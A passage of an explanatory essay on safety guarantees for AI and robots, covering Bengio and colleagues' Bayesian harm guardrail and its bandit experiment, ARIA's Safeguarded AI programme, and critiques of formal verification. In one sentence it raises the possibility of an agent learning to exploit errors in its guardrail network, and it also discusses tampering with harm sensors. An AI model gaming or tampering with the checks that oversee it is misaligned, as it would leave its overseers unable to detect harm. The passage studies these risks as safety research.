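Bengio and colleagues also prove a version for independent observations that needs no α. It uses the theory with the highest product of current probability and predicted harm. After enough observations, this theory predicts at least as much harm as the true theory. But the theorem does not give the number of observations needed, so a developer could not tell when the guarantee starts to hold.

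### What the theories have to contain

Both theorems assume that the true theory is among those considered and has a prior above zero. Suppose the bowl is ceramic but somebody has left a fork in the soup, and none of the robot's theories includes forks. The cautious estimate could then be zero for an action that starts a fire. More data may not help, because with independent observations the probabilities settle on the theories that fit the data best overall, and these may still be wrong about a rare danger.

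The developer also has to choose α without knowing which theory is true. With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ = 5%, α must be below about 5×10⁻⁵, so the guardrail has to account for some very improbable theories.

Ruling out a pessimistic theory can take many clean trials. Suppose one theory predicts that a robot never breaks a glass, another predicts that it breaks 1% of them, and they agree on everything else. If these are the only theories and start out equally likely, the guardrail needs 365 clean trials to drop the pessimistic one at δ = 5%. If they are the last two remaining of 1,024, it needs 988. The zero-failure formula needs only 299 for the same 1% rate. The Bayesian method can do better only if the theories connect the rare harm to something common. For example, a theory that predicts frequent breakage because the robot grips too hard also predicts high force readings, which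 a developer can check without breaking any glasses.

The system must record harm correctly. If a force sensor stops registering dangerous contacts, a theory about what the sensor records will fit the data better than a theory about what happens to people. Bengio and colleagues show that, for a small enough α, both theories are likely to remain under consideration until the first recording failure. If tampering with the sensor counts as harm under the theory about people, the guardrail can try to block the first attempt.

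### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated gambling game. In each episode, an agent chooses among ten options up to 25 times. Each option has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which features increase the reward. Each of the 1,024 possible lists corresponds to one theory. The agent prefers high rewards, but if a reward exceeds a threshold, the game explodes and the episode ends.

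Over 10,000 episodes, the outcome depended largely on α. When α was close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. When α was close to 1, the guardrail blocked few actions and the agent often died. At intermediate values, the guardrail performed about as well as one that averaged the theories, sometimes with fewer deaths and more reward and sometimes with more deaths and less reward.

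The theorem explains little of this performance. With 1,024 equally likely theories, it gives no assurance when α is above 1/1,024, so any higher setting is a tuning choice. At high values of α, the guardrail usually underestimated the danger of actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

The experiment also included a guardrail with access to the true list. It too allowed many deaths when the limit was a 10% chance of harm per action, because 25 actions at that limit have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion.

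One of the 1,024 theories was always exactly right, so the experiment does not show what happens when none is. A computer can update 1,024 probabilities exactly, but a robot would have to consider far more theories and would need a neural network to approximate their probabilities. Bengio and colleagues list the network's errors as an open problem, including the possibility that the agent learns to exploit them.

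### ARIA's programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded a programme, Safeguarded AI, that attempts to put these ideas into practice. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists the programme's budget as £59 million. David Dalrymple, the lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, launched the programme and is now its technical adviser, and Nora Ammann has taken over as director. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper" AI and use it to make products with quantitative safety guarantees. The programme's funding page lists energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications as intended applications.

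ARIA has since dropped much of this plan. It cancelled an £18 million award for machine-learning research and put the money into software tools for mathematical modelling and proof. It also cancelled the second funding round for cyber-physical systems, in which software interacts with physical processes. Projects from the first round will continue to their scheduled end, and a few may be extended. Eight new projects, sharing £22 million, will test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure.

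ARIA describes one physical-system project in detail, SAILS, which concerns pharmaceutical supply chains. The team has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes and identified promising applications. It is now working with industrial partners. This is useful groundwork, but much more would be needed to bound how often a robot injures someone.

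In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 thesis, Ammann gives two reasons for the new direction: AI has advanced faster than expected, and an international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers has become less likely. Neither reason implies that proofs about physical machines have failed, but the change leaves the idea largely untested. The thesis mentions robotics in human environments only as an example of a possible application, and the programme ends in 2027.

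### Dickson's objections

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that mathematical proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. His main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had formally verified that bugs would not make its onboard software fail, but their proofs did not cover the landing itself or a defective transistor in the computer. Mars missions have failed about half the time, and software accounts for about a fifth of that risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

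Dickson also doubts that anyone could model the most serious threats or measure the initial conditions a model needs. In 2022, researchers simulated one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A map of a millionth of a human brain took years to make and filled 1.4 petabytes. He expects AI to help with finding proofs, but sees much less evidence that it will soon help with modelling and measurement.

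Even a perfect proof would apply to a particular design, and a buyer could not easily check that a machine matches that design. Dickson thinks such proofs would require continuous physical inspections.

The biological examples show how hard it would be to prove a new virus harmless, but they have little bearing on robots. A proof that a robot arm brakes before it reaches a person requires distances, speeds and braking forces, not a model of every cell. His point about starting conditions is more relevant to robots, though in a different form. A proof about a home robot would need facts the robot may not know, such as that a bowl contains metal or that a shelf is loose.

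Dickson also takes the programme's guarantees to mean failure rates of zero, but the programme's definition includes upper bounds on the probability of harm. He still expects formal verification to make self-driving cars safer by checking their approximate world models on the road. The real disagreement is whether anyone can bound the difference between the model and the world.

### Replies from the programme

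Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model, and reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the robot is proven safe in the model for n steps, it stays safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. As with other per-step guarantees, ε must be around one in a million for the result to be useful over an hour at ten steps a second.

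Someone still has to show that ε is so small. A developer could do this by comparing the model's predictions with the robot's sensor measurements. If steps were independent, three million steps without a mismatch, or about 83 hours of operation, would be enough at 95% confidence. But steps within one run are not independent, and the robot would have to operate in a representative sample of homes. The model-based proof would then depend on a statistical test and its sampling assumptions.

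They also reply that an AI capable of carrying out complicated, dangerous plans would show that accurate world models are possible. This may be a good argument about superhuman AI, but it does not help with robots, since a clumsy robot can crush a hand without any understanding of the world. Finally, they argue that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true, but some approaches need far fewer assumptions than others.

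Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the programme, replied in a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that he agreed with most of Dickson's specific comments but drew different conclusions. He expects both AI's mathematical ability and the threats from powerful adversaries to grow quickly, so the slow adoption of formal methods so far may not predict future adoption.

Ammann addresses several of the same problems. Her thesis describes guarantees relative to a formal model. She wants people to focus on checking the specifications and assumptions while AI does most of the proving. During operation, a monitor would compare observations with the model, and a backup controller could take over when they disagree. This is a sensible defence if the disagreement shows up early, but with a metal bowl in a microwave, the first sign might be sparks. Ammann also accepts that outsiders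 need good reason to believe that a proof applies to the actual system, and says that this requires further work.

### Safe "modulo assumptions"

The researcher David Manheim defended a narrower claim about self-driving cars. He proposed starting with a formally verified operating-system kernel and adding measured failure rates for the sensors. Simple, provable code would then allow a neural network's driving commands only if they followed Mobileye's rules. He originally wrote that if everyone obeyed the rules, such cars would have accidents only when their sensors were wrong.

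A critic pointed out that the car might also misjudge a slippery road or misread the road layout, and that real pedestrians do not behave as the rules assume. Manheim changed "have" accidents to "cause" accidents in the claim and added exceptions, such as pedestrians who jump into the road. Like Mobileye's rules, the revised claim is about blame, not the number of collisions. Another critic doubted that the code could work as a filter, arguing that it would either restrict the car so much that it drove badly or allow actions that nobody could prove safe.

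The computer scientist Tom Dietterich argued that safety in an open world cannot be proved, because the car would need to recognise perfectly when it faces something unfamiliar, such as a kangaroo or a new kind of personal transport. He suggested the name "provable safety modulo assumptions", meaning safety that is proven if the listed assumptions hold, and proposed measuring progress by how far researchers can reduce those assumptions. Manheim agreed and changed his title accordingly, but maintained that proofs about narrower problems are still possible.

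In the same discussion, Omohundro called for manufacturers to provide safety certificates that a computer can check. These would fit well with Dietterich's proposal if each certificate listed its assumptions. A computer can check that the certificate's conclusion follows from those assumptions, but showing that the assumptions are true requires real-world evidence.

### Which objections also apply to statistical guarantees

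The table compares a proof based on a world model with a bound calculated from random trials of the real machine.

| Objection | Proof from a world model | Bound from real trials |
|---|---|---|
| The model of the physical world is inadequate | Applies | Does not apply |
| Nobody can measure the starting conditions | Applies | Does not apply |
| The machine may not match its description | Applies | Applies if it differs from those tested |
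| Harm is hard to define | Applies | Applies, but people can judge each outcome |
| Something new may appear | Applies | Applies if it appears after the test |

Dickson's main objections do not apply to real trials, because the tester needs no theory of how a glass breaks. A random sample of homes also includes loose shelves and badly lit kitchens about as often as they occur, even if nobody measures them. The objections do apply to statistical methods that use a simulator, and to barrier certificates, which need a model of the robot's motion or its disturbances. A developer who fully accepts the objections can therefore still certify failure rates high enough to test directly, but has no practical way to certify a rate of one in a billion.

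Dietterich's objection applies to both kinds of guarantee, but more strongly to proofs from a world model. Such a proof can miss any hazard that the designers left out of the model, including one that has existed for decades. Random trials include existing hazards whether or not anyone has thought of them, so 2,995 trials without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, a total failure rate above 0.1% from all existing causes. They provide no evidence about hazards that appear later, such as a new type of scooter.
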